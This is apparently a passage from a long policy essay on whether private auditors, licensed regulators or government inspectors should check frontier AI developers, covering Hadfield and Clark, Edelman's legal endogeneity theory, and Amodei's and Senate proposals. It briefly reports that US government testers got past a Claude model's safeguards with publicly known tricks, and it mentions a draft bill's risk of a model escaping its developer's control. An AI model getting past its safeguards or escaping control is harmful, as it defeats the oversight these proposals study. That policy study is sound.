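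Some people who hold this view see private checkers mainly as a way to make up for regulators' small budgets. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of laws that make companies police their business partners, argues that this approach gives "resource-strapped regulators promising tools", but that a badly designed version would create "unaccountable authority".

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that regulating AI will take new technology, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically or probes a model for weaknesses. They doubt that governments would invent it even if they could hire the engineers: "This is just not what the public sector is good at." Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that builds its own tests for frontier models, is some evidence against this view. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University,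 and Clark works at Anthropic, a company their scheme would regulate.

### Punishing whoever could have refused

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit a wrong nor gain most from it, but who might have prevented it. Gatekeeper liability, as he defines it, falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, which turns a wrongdoer's business contacts into "de facto cops on the beat". For example, a company that needs an accountant's signature to sell shares cannot easily sell them on false figures if every accountant refuses to sign.

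Using private gatekeepers to enforce rules makes sense only under certain conditions. Boatright (2007), in slides for a talk on financial intermediaries, lists Kraakman's. Punishing the wrongdoer directly must be ineffective, and the market must give the gatekeeper too little reason to refuse to help the wrongdoer. Legal rules must also be able to make the gatekeeper stop the wrong reliably and at low cost.

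Sanctions law comes close to meeting all of these, with the bank as gatekeeper. Orveyev, the invented businessman, may live beyond the reach of American courts, so the threat of a fine does little to deter him. Without a legal penalty, a bank might welcome his deposits. But it can refuse him an account, and checking his name costs little, so the law fines the bank. The theory explains much less about the vendor that supplied the bank's list, which has no account to refuse him and pays no fine for a missing alias.

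It is easy to argue that direct punishment is weak for frontier AI, since the highest fine in Illinois is $3 million and a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay. It is less clear that auditors can withhold anything developers need. A European notified body can withhold the certificate a product needs, but an Illinois auditor can only report its findings, and the Attorney General or the public has to act on them.

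Even where a gatekeeper can refuse, making it liable needs justification. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that this liability supplements penalties on companies and on the individuals responsible. Its supporters must therefore show that the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to prove. A legislature that thinks the Illinois fine is too small could multiply it by a hundred instead of making auditors liable.

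### A market in licensed regulators

Kraakman wrote about firms that already had their own business, such as accountants and lawyers, while Hadfield and Clark want governments to build a new industry. They circulated the first version of their proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, and published a more developed version in a law journal in 2026.

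In their scheme, the government sets the outcome that regulation must achieve, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. It then licenses private regulators, commercial or non-profit, and requires companies to buy regulatory services from one of them, though companies can switch. Each regulator decides how to achieve the outcome. One might analyse data from the cars and warn the manufacturer about dangerous patterns, while another might require changes to the driving software. The contract lets the regulator impose requirements and, where the government has authorised it, collect fines.

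Hadfield and Clark want this division of labour to fix two faults in how rules are made now. Legislators cannot write technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry standards bodies have the expertise, but they end up deciding questions of value, such as how to measure discrimination, without answering to voters. Hadfield and Clark would have elected governments decide those questions and private regulators compete over technical methods.

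Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each must show that it achieves the government's outcomes to get and keep a licence. This is their reply to the worry that companies will buy from whichever regulator is most lenient. For example, a low-priced regulator would lose its licence if its clients' cars crashed too often.

They also sketch how this could work for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If the aim were to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, the government would announce when it expects to license red-teaming firms and when every frontier developer must have a contract with one. A group of experts would judge applicants against the general principle that their testing must justify high confidence that a model won't help non-state groups make dangerous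 toxins, even under the best known attacks. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine the licensed firms often at first, and replace the principle with more specific requirements as they learned more.

Private regulators could also operate across borders without a treaty. In an example about facial recognition, seven regulators each use one of three methods. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the one that relies on panels of human judges, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that only audit training data. A company that passes one training-data audit can sell in Canada and Japan, and a company that passes a statistical test of its system's results can sell in all three countries. Each government keeps its own goals, and companies need fewer separate approvals.

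Private regulators could extend a government's reach. In Hadfield and Clark's example, instead of watching perhaps 1,000 companies that build AI in some field, a government would watch five or ten private regulators, who would each watch a hundred or more. This gain nearly disappears for frontier models. The White House accord has six signatories, so five regulators would have about one client each. Each regulator would also depend on its client for most of its income from this work. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field with only two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Their scheme therefore suits hiring software or self-driving cars better than the red-teaming case they use to illustrate it.

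### How California's verification organisations differ

California's independent verification organisations resemble licensed private regulators in that a state agency approves them and can remove them, but their power comes from a different source.

| | Regulatory markets | California's verification organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company use one? | Yes | No |
| Who says what counts as safe? | Government sets the outcomes | Agency sets criteria for the organisations, which propose their own benchmarks |
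| Power over the company | Requirements and, if authorised, fines | None beyond the assessment |
| What the government examines | Results among the regulator's clients | Staff, methods, independence and conflicts of interest |
| What the company gains | Permission to operate | A relevant piece of evidence if someone sues it |

Hadfield and Clark would create demand for private checkers by requiring developers to use them, and would police the checkers' quality by looking at outcomes. California instead offers developers a small legal benefit for volunteering, and mostly examines a checker's qualifications rather than its results. Developers that expect a bad assessment can choose not to ask for one, so the first to volunteer will probably be those with the least to hide.

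A larger legal benefit would attract more developers, and some advocates of verification want a safe harbour, which would protect developers that pass from certain lawsuits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects lawsuits over its model to cost $10 million and a safe harbour would halve that. It would willingly pay $2 million for verification. But the protection is worth $5 million whether the verifier searched hard or barely looked, so the developer has an incentive to choose the easiest approved verifier. People harmed by the model would lose part of their claim. A safe harbour therefore makes the agency's control over the verifiers more important. Under California's weaker protection, a court can still hear evidence that the verification was poor.

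### Why Britain started with people

The British government decided in 2025 that it was too early to license firms in this market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It counts more than 524 companies in the British market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and employed an estimated 12,500 people. Independent firms make up a fairly small part of that market, and the roadmap names four obstacles to their growth.

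Buyers cannot tell how good the services are. Certificates of skill in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. The department also cited a World Privacy Forum report, which found that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

Firms also struggle to hire because the work requires a person or team that knows machine learning, law and standards. There is no clear route into the work, so firms train auditors themselves. Clients often withhold information that assessors need, either because they want to protect trade secrets or because nobody has settled what an assessor needs to see. Investors have little reason to fund new testing methods, and assurance firms know too little about how developers build their systems to design such methods well.

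British assurance firms say that they too have trouble getting access to information, which weakens one of the main arguments for private checkers, that companies will open their files to a firm more readily than to an official. The department suggested transparency standards, technical fixes and guidelines on what to share. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one such fix, a secure enclave in which an outsider can test a model without either side revealing confidential information to the other.

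To improve quality, the department compared certifying individual assessors, certifying procedures such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It preferred to start with individuals. Certifying a procedure requires agreement on the right procedure, and the department feared that certificates would lead people to assume a consensus that doesn't exist. Certificates also go out of date as methods improve, and they cost money. In cybersecurity, approval under a comparable scheme took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the price. Accrediting firms is also hard because standards are lacking, although UKAS was already piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies' AI management systems.

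Professional registration could in principle provide the threat that the case for private checkers depends on, since a person struck off a register loses their livelihood. The department thought that creating a regulator for the profession immediately might be premature. It instead promised a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, none of which would take away an assessor's licence. These measures address competence, and the four obstacles the department identified do not include assessors' dependence on the companies that pay them.

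### Auditors ask for rules for auditors

Auditors have called for regulation of their trade since the White House accord promised them work without specifying who was qualified to do it. Besides identifying gaps in the accord, Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of each assessment's quality. Reports should state what the assessor left out, because a customer may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. She judges an evaluator's independence by what happens when it finds a serious security flaw and the developer responds by trying to narrow the scope of the evaluation.

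In *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary for Federal News Network, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from being undercut by those who don't do the work properly. Sullivan also leads the working group that wrote a body of knowledge for AI auditors. A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025) records auditors' effort, at workshops in Spain, to turn their work into a recognised profession.

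These proposals would help the people who make them, because requiring accreditation would keep out newer competitors of firms such as Desai's, possibly including research groups that understand models better than audit firms do. Even so, Sullivan's argument deserves attention because it reflects badly on his own trade. If poor auditors can undercut good ones, buyers are not paying for strictness, and an auditor's reputation alone doesn't protect the public.

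CPA Practice Advisor's column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* proposes American accounting as a model for fixing the state's audit rule. Congress responded to the 1929 crash with the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934. In the column's account, these acts "decided who was qualified to look" rather than testing companies. The column recommends the same approach for AI, including independence standards, peer review and accreditation. The 1933 Act also let investors sue an accountant who had certified false figures in a company's offering documents. Accountants therefore faced the kind of liability Kraakman describes from the start of the federal system, but the Illinois legislature has created no equivalent for AI auditors.

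### What the argument has to assume

Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends on a government being able to see whether a private regulator is doing its job. Unlike car accidents, catastrophes from frontier models are too rare for the government to judge a regulator by counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless regulator's clients each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careful regulator's clients each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If each regulator has three clients for ten years, the careful one has a 97 percent chance of seeing no catastrophes, and the careless one still has a 74 percent chance. The government probably couldn't tell them apart by outcomes until after a catastrophe had happened.

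A government would have to test the private regulators instead. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials try to break into drone systems that a private regulator has passed. Officials could likewise give a red-teaming firm a model with a known hidden weakness and see whether the firm finds it, much as an auditor can test a bank's screening software by entering altered names. But these tests take skilled public employees, and the shortage of such people was the reason for using private firms. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme reduces the need for them but doesn't remove it.

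The government's threat to withdraw a private regulator's licence must also be credible. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite two cases of weak oversight. Credit rating agencies, which misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, faced neither liability for their errors nor formal government oversight. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors had reported inadequate oversight before the two 737 MAX crashes. In a small market, a government with only two licensed regulators will also hesitate to close one, because that would leave the other with a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark propose limiting market share and making it easy to switch regulators, but they concede that no design can make up for a government unwilling to act.

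How the government pays private regulators may matter as much as how it punishes them. *Both eyes open* (2023) presents a mathematical model of regulatory markets in which AI companies and regulators adjust their behaviour to whatever benefits them most. In the model, rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe conduct works badly, because companies adapt to how closely regulators look and regulators lose the incentive to improve. It works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The model also assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator, which neither California nor the White House has done.

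Where the law sets no firm minimum for quality, the argument depends on competition, and therefore on buyers who want strict auditors. Unlike a bank under strict liability, a developer that needs a report only to satisfy a law may do better with a lenient auditor. Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, doubts that compliance firms face much pressure from other sources. They rarely end up in court, partly because of *in pari delicto*, a doctrine that bars a party that shares the blame for a wrong from suing another participant over it. A company that broke the law may therefore be unable to recover from an adviser who negligently told it that all was well. Shapira wants judges to rethink the doctrine and to give shareholders access to the documents that show what such advisers did.

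## The case that private checkers turn law into paperwork

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, described a problem that would remain even if licences and liability kept every private checker honest. In her theory of legal endogeneity ("endogenous" means produced from within), companies end up deciding what the laws that bind them mean. Legislators write a vague rule, companies respond with procedures they design themselves, and judges come to accept those procedures as proof of compliance.

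### How a procedure becomes the law

Edelman developed the theory from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination at work, but only in general terms. Neither Title VII nor the related statutes required employers to adopt any particular policy or office, so employers could not know in advance what a court would expect.

Personnel managers, lawyers and consultants devised anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures, formal evaluations and equal-opportunity offices, and recommended them to executives as protection against lawsuits. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, Dobbin writes that Edelman shows personnel managers and diversity experts exaggerated the legal risk to get companies to adopt these measures.

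Companies then copied grievance procedures from one another. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) traced the spread of these procedures for nonunion employees. Civil rights laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and the employers most exposed to that pressure were large, close to government, or had a separate personnel department. Installing a grievance procedure gave an employer the appearance of due process, whether or not any complaint ever succeeded.

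The courts were the last to accept the procedures. Defence lawyers pointed to them, and judges, most of whom had led organisations and represented large ones, recognised them as signs of good management. Dobbin writes that judges at first mentioned grievance procedures only occasionally, and later treated them as relevant but not enough to clear an employer. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence in some harassment cases. Companies without the procedures could now see that they worked in court, and so had a reason to install them.

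This sequence can occur even if everyone involved acts in good faith, so the theory is different from an accusation of fraud, such as the allegation that the compliance start-up Delve fabricated reports.

### What judges did with the procedures

The last step is the easiest to test, because judges write down their reasons. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. According to a follow-up on the same data, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), the team searched a legal database for district and appeal court opinions under five civil rights statutes, put them in date order and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then recorded how each judge treated 45 types of "structure", such as written policies,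 complaint procedures and systems of progressive discipline.

The students coded an opinion as deferring to a structure if the judge used it as a sign of nondiscrimination in one of three ways. The judge might never ask whether the structure was adequate, might call it adequate while reciting facts that showed otherwise, or might admit that it was inadequate and rely on it anyway. The students excluded any opinion in which the judge looked even briefly at whether the structure worked, so the count is probably too low.

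*Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, just after the sample ends, is a clear example. An employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to complain first to that supervisor, and it didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the company, because "any reasonable policy will do". A Mississippi court had looked more closely in 1986, when an employer refused a woman a promotion under its rule against employing relatives. The judges found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and that the promotion would not have broken it anyway, and they ruled for the woman.

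Deference grew more common as the procedures spread. District judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. Appeal courts in the sample never deferred before 1980, but by the mid-1990s they deferred in almost 30 percent of opinions.

Employees were also more likely to lose when judges deferred to their employers' structures. Employees won at least part of their case in 43 percent of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues estimated the effect of deference, controlling for factors such as the type of claim, the court, the year and the judge's politics. Each structure that a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, which would lower an average 43 percent chance to about 20 percent. Each structure that a judge examined and approved cut the odds by about 70 percent. Unexamined structures therefore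 helped employers nearly as much as approved ones, and judges deferred to almost twice as many as they examined and approved.

A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the policy only to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions can't settle this, but they offer some evidence against it. The link between policy and ruling persists when they compare opinions by the same judge, and it is strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favour employees more. It also holds when employers ask to win intentional discrimination claims without a trial, a stage at which the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee.

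These tests don't rule out that employees with weak cases had lawyers who never challenged the procedures, so judges had no reason to examine the procedures and the employees lost on other grounds. Krieger and colleagues argue that the direction of cause doesn't matter, because employers who read the opinions will conclude either way that ineffective procedures protect them. That is a fair defence of the theory's feedback loop, but it doesn't show that the procedures caused these particular employees to lose.

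Judges deferred most when the employee had little power, and when the law required them to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent. The second condition fits frontier AI well. A developer's testing procedure is written down, but nobody can observe in advance whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

### Checking the system of checks

Judges see a company's procedures only when somebody sues, but auditors examine them routinely. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power of the London School of Economics argued that auditing had spread from finance into much of public life as a ritual of verification. Auditors cannot recheck everything an organisation does, so they examine how it checks itself. A hospital that reviews every death by the approved method could pass such an audit even while more patients die. The report would still reassure outsiders,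 who may take it as a judgment on the care.

Organisations then have a reason to prefer work that leaves records. LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, an account of Power's research, links this to the spread of risk management. Companies had to be able to show auditors their risk systems, which led to what many practitioners came to call box-ticking, or producing evidence of compliance without achieving the rule's purpose. The financial crisis showed that risks that were easy to audit had received more attention than difficult and complex ones, and that a focus on single firms had hidden the danger in the connections between them. Illinois's auditors will also examine one developer at a time.

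Power interprets why audits disappoint but does not measure how often they do. Examining controls is also sensible if the auditor tests whether they work. An auditor who runs altered names through a bank's screening software learns much more about which customers it would miss than one who confirms only that the bank has software and a policy. The wording of the White House accord could cover either kind of audit.

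### Privacy law and its software vendors

The professionals in Edelman's account mostly worked inside companies or advised them one at a time. Software vendors sell the same answer to many companies at once, and Ari Waldman, a law professor, found in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that they shape privacy law by doing so. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's literature.

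This case also starts with a vague law. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires privacy "by design and by default", but regulators and scholars have not settled what that means in practice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) faults companies for failing to give "adequate" notice of what they do with data, but has never defined the word. It brings only about ten privacy cases a year, so companies have plenty of time to act on their own interpretation before a court gives a different one.

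Under that reading, companies often focus on risks to themselves rather than to the people whose data they hold, whom the GDPR is meant to protect. A deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the programmes he had seen were "more based on organizational risks", such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A company that thinks this way can treat a privacy impact assessment, which should identify threats to users, as a file to show investigators. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying of a design, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

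In ProMarket's *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection*, Waldman describes what the vendors sell. A trade association's report profiled 51 privacy technology vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later. Almost 72 percent of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving general GDPR compliance, although most products covered at most two or three of its many requirements. JLINC Labs, which had 13 employees and no lawyers, said its technology "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation". Before an engineer can write code to record a user's consent, someone at the vendor must decide what counts as consent. Every customer then receives that decision with the software, as banks receive a default match threshold.

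Companies that settle with the FTC, as Google and Facebook did, must submit an assessment by an independent third party about every two years. Waldman considers some of these assessments merely symbolic. An assessment can rest on assertions, whereas an audit requires the auditor to review the evidence and reach independent conclusions.

The evidence on what vendors claim is solid, and anyone can check the advertisements. The interviews are weaker evidence about the whole industry, because a small group of conference-goers and former employees may not be typical. Waldman also did not measure whether the vendors' customers protect users worse than companies that write their own rules. Some customers would surely do worse alone, and Waldman accepts that vendors can give a start-up expertise it lacks.

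### The criticism of AI audits

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, warned lawmakers in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) against making audits the centre of AI policy. It argued that such a policy could strengthen the largest companies, which have the most resources to carry out audits and the most influence over what counts as an audit. The policy could also distract from firmer measures, such as banning certain uses. An audit typically tests how well a system performs, not whether anyone should use it. For example, a face recognition system that is equally accurate for every ethnic group could pass a bias audit, yet police could use it to track protesters.

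Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu gave a narrower warning in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. Audit-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means using a weak or poorly defined audit to make a harmful system look acceptable. They wanted clear answers on who conducts an audit, what it covers and which standard applies. They wanted better audits, while AI Now wants lawmakers to rely on audits less.

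The American rules of 2026 contain many of the conditions that Edelman's theory starts from. The practices that the six signatories of the White House accord agree on may determine what "best practices" means in Illinois's law. In California, a voluntary audit will be relevant evidence but will not decide a case, as was true of grievance procedures before 1998. How much more weight courts give AI audits will depend largely on whether judges in the first lawsuits ask what the auditor tested.

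Illinois's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is harder to turn into a procedure, because a company has much less room to choose what counts as a lie than to choose its own tests and paperwork. Waldman found that the duty not to lie was also the clearest part of the FTC's privacy rules.

### Diluting a rule, rewriting it, and overdoing it

Critics say that compliance intermediaries dilute the rule, rewrite it, and make companies over-cautious. They often treat these as one claim, but each needs different evidence. The three are fairly easy to distinguish in sanctions screening.

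Suppose a bank buys screening software, sets the match threshold too high, and opens an account for Orveyev, the invented businessman on the sanctions list. This is dilution. The prohibition hasn't changed in meaning and the bank has broken it, so closer inspection would help.

Rewriting the law would require the authorities to change their view of what it demands. If the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, treated screening at a popular vendor's default of 84 as full compliance, a bank that let Orveyev in at that setting would have done nothing wrong. More inspectors would not help, because they would apply the new standard and find that the bank had met it. Strict liability has so far prevented this, although careful screening can reduce the penalty.

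Over-caution harms other people. Dzhamal Orleyev, the stranger with a similar name, may lose his account because clearing him costs the bank more than his business is worth. This can happen without anyone weakening the rule, and a vendor or consultant who profits from fear of fines may be partly to blame.

The study of judges is evidence about rewriting, and most of Waldman's interviews are evidence about dilution. Neither measures over-caution, and the main support for that claim here is Dobbin's report that experts exaggerated legal risk. All three claims can be true of one company, since an employer may buy far more diversity training than any law requires and still promote people unfairly. But a critic who says that AI audits will both approve dangerous models and overload small developers with paperwork has to prove each part separately.

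### When procedures do change conduct

Some procedures work. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) on which measures raised the number of women and minority managers. Agreements with federal regulators that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion were effective. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and some may have done harm. The agreements gave companies a tangible goal and an outsider who would hold them to account.

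Fear of the law can also help. Waldman observes that fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue under the GDPR persuaded executives to take privacy seriously and gave privacy staff a say in decisions. A compliance officer who talks only about the company's risk may still get funding for a safeguard that protects users.

Illinois's audits have one of the two features that made the hiring agreements work. An outsider will check whether a developer kept its promises, but the developer chooses those promises and can later weaken them.

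A deeper objection is that a vague law may have no clear meaning to dilute. If Congress had no view on grievance procedures in 1964, a judge who accepts one has not obviously departed from what Congress wanted. Legislators often write broad standards so that practice and official guidance can fill them in. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar whom Waldman cites for the opposing view, argues that vague GDPR terms become clear when read alongside guidance from the European data protection authorities.

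The objection works better for some cases than for others. A rule's purpose can be clear even when its method is not. A complaint procedure that sends a woman to the man harassing her is clearly faulty, even without a complete theory of discrimination. Federal guidelines had already described such procedures as inadequate, but the judge in *Leopold* set the guidelines aside as non-binding. Frontier AI offers fewer easy cases. Legislators want to prevent catastrophes but have not decided how strict a developer's limits should be. The companies' best practices may be the first to give some of these rules definite content, so critics will struggle to show what the practices diluted. These practices will also be hard to replace, because companies that interpret a rule first can build their systems around their reading before a court or regulator offers another.

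### What would count against the theory

Edelman's theory risks explaining every outcome, because researchers can call a procedure symbolic if it fails and substantive if it succeeds. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of her book, lists as an open question under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. Unless researchers say beforehand which procedures they expect to be ineffective, hardly any result could refute the theory.

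It would count against Edelman's theory if judges examined procedures more often as they spread, if companies that adopted them improved measurably compared with similar companies that had not, or if companies were penalized even when their paperwork was in order. Sanctions enforcement is a partial example of the last. In its case against the payments company Payoneer, OFAC did not accept having screening software as sufficient. Edelman's theory grew out of a law that judges had to interpret, and it seems to fit less well under strict liability.

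Evidence on frontier AI will start to arrive after 2028. The theory would look weaker if Illinois's auditors reported serious deviations at developers with complete documentation, if the Attorney General sued over conduct that an auditor had passed, or if the six companies' best practices required something that none of them already did. It would look stronger if officials began to cite clean audits as a reason not to investigate. Clean reports alone would not settle the question, because careful developers would get them too. Audits of hiring tools may give an answer sooner, because employers make hiring decisions every day and outsiders can count them.

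## The case for public inspectors and built-in technical checks

Illinois will let a developer choose its auditor, and the White House accord gives its six signatories the same freedom. Supporters of a third view accept that arrangement for many rules, but where a failure could kill people, they want government inspectors or checks built into the product, so that less depends on a firm the company pays.

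Their argument is largely about timing, because fines, lost licences and damaged reputations punish a careless checker only after something has gone wrong. That works tolerably for sanctions, since a bank that discovers it has opened an account for Orveyev, the invented businessman, can freeze his money and pay a fine. But once a model has helped someone make a weapon, nobody can undo that help, and no auditor could pay for the damage. An inspector who can halt the work beforehand doesn't depend on the threat of punishment.

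### What bank and nuclear inspectors can do

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest ones year-round. The banks fund this through a compulsory fee that rises with their size. Each bank therefore pays for its own inspection, as a company pays its auditor, but it doesn't pick its examiners, negotiate their fee or decide which files they may read.

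The examiners usually first tell the bank privately what to fix. If the bank doesn't fix it, the OCC can order it to stop a practice and can remove its executives. The Federal Reserve went further in 2018 with Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened accounts without customers' consent. It barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 and kept that limit for seven years.

The United States regulates nuclear power in much the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at power plants, largely at the operators' expense. The inspectors can enter any part of the plant unannounced, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down.

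### Government testers of AI models

Britain and the United States both have public bodies that test frontier models, but with far weaker powers. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament. Developers show it unreleased models voluntarily.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order by President Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with it in August 2024. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute and redirected it towards national security and standards. Because no statute requires the office to exist, officials can change or close it without asking Congress.

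The two institutes published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. They had access to the model before its release and tested it on biology, cyberattacks and software engineering. The American testers also attacked its safeguards with publicly known tricks and got past them in most cases. Both institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Anthropic had released the model the month before, and neither institute could have prevented the release.

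Government testers don't need the developer's fee, so they have less reason than a hired auditor to please it. But they need its permission, and a developer that disliked a report could give them less time or show them less of the model next time. The European Commission is better placed because of its new powers under the AI Act.

### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to make some of this compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he outlines a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general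 pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The embedded evaluators would work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Dario Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), cites bank supervisors as the precedent. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports passages that would let states go further than the federal law in most areas and would give companies that comply no safe harbour from lawsuits.

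Anthropic had pitched a more detailed draft bill to lawmakers in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

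The developers may pay those evaluators, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The state would have the power to stop a model, but would often learn why it should from an evaluator the developer pays. Because the draft uses the word "imminent", officials could act only once the disaster was close, whereas Illinois uses almost the same casualty and dollar thresholds to define the risks a developer must plan for. The draft would also override some state laws, which fits poorly with what Amodei wrote six weeks later.

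### The stopped Senate bill

Congress has passed none of this. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill on mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did so, as *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports. Trump and the six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day. Warner's bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped from passing this way that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

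In separate bipartisan talks, negotiators had drafted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Cruz's objection was not a vote on the bill's substance, and Warner has promised to keep trying. But the bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate, though the White House may be reluctant.

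### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is that Anthropic wants the law to require what it already does, which would cost it little and its rivals more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to the September essay, Dave Karpf makes this case from the other side of politics. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and would rather see the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers more aggressively.

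A company can profit from a good rule, so its motive is weak evidence against the rule. A better test is whether a proposal would bind Anthropic against its will. A power to block training would do that, as would full liability in court. The narrow trigger in the October draft is much easier to criticise on these grounds than the essay is.

Karpf's other, stronger objection concerns the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have desks in banks "because the government requires them" and backs that requirement with heavy fines. Without that legal backing, he expects embedded evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and expects that if they earn a fifth of what the people beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

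The November outline meets half of this by making access a legal duty. But the evaluators Amodei has in mind are outside organisations such as METR, a research group that tests frontier models, not public officials. Being "embedded" wouldn't give them an examiner's power to issue orders.

### Checking where a chip is

The other way to rely less on paid checkers is to build the check into the product. The most advanced proposal concerns AI chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. Exporters depend heavily on buyers' declarations and audits, and smugglers have allegedly passed audits by using dummy servers (Kozlowskyj, 2026, *AI Chip Smuggling*).

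A chip can help prove its location by answering a ping from a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes.

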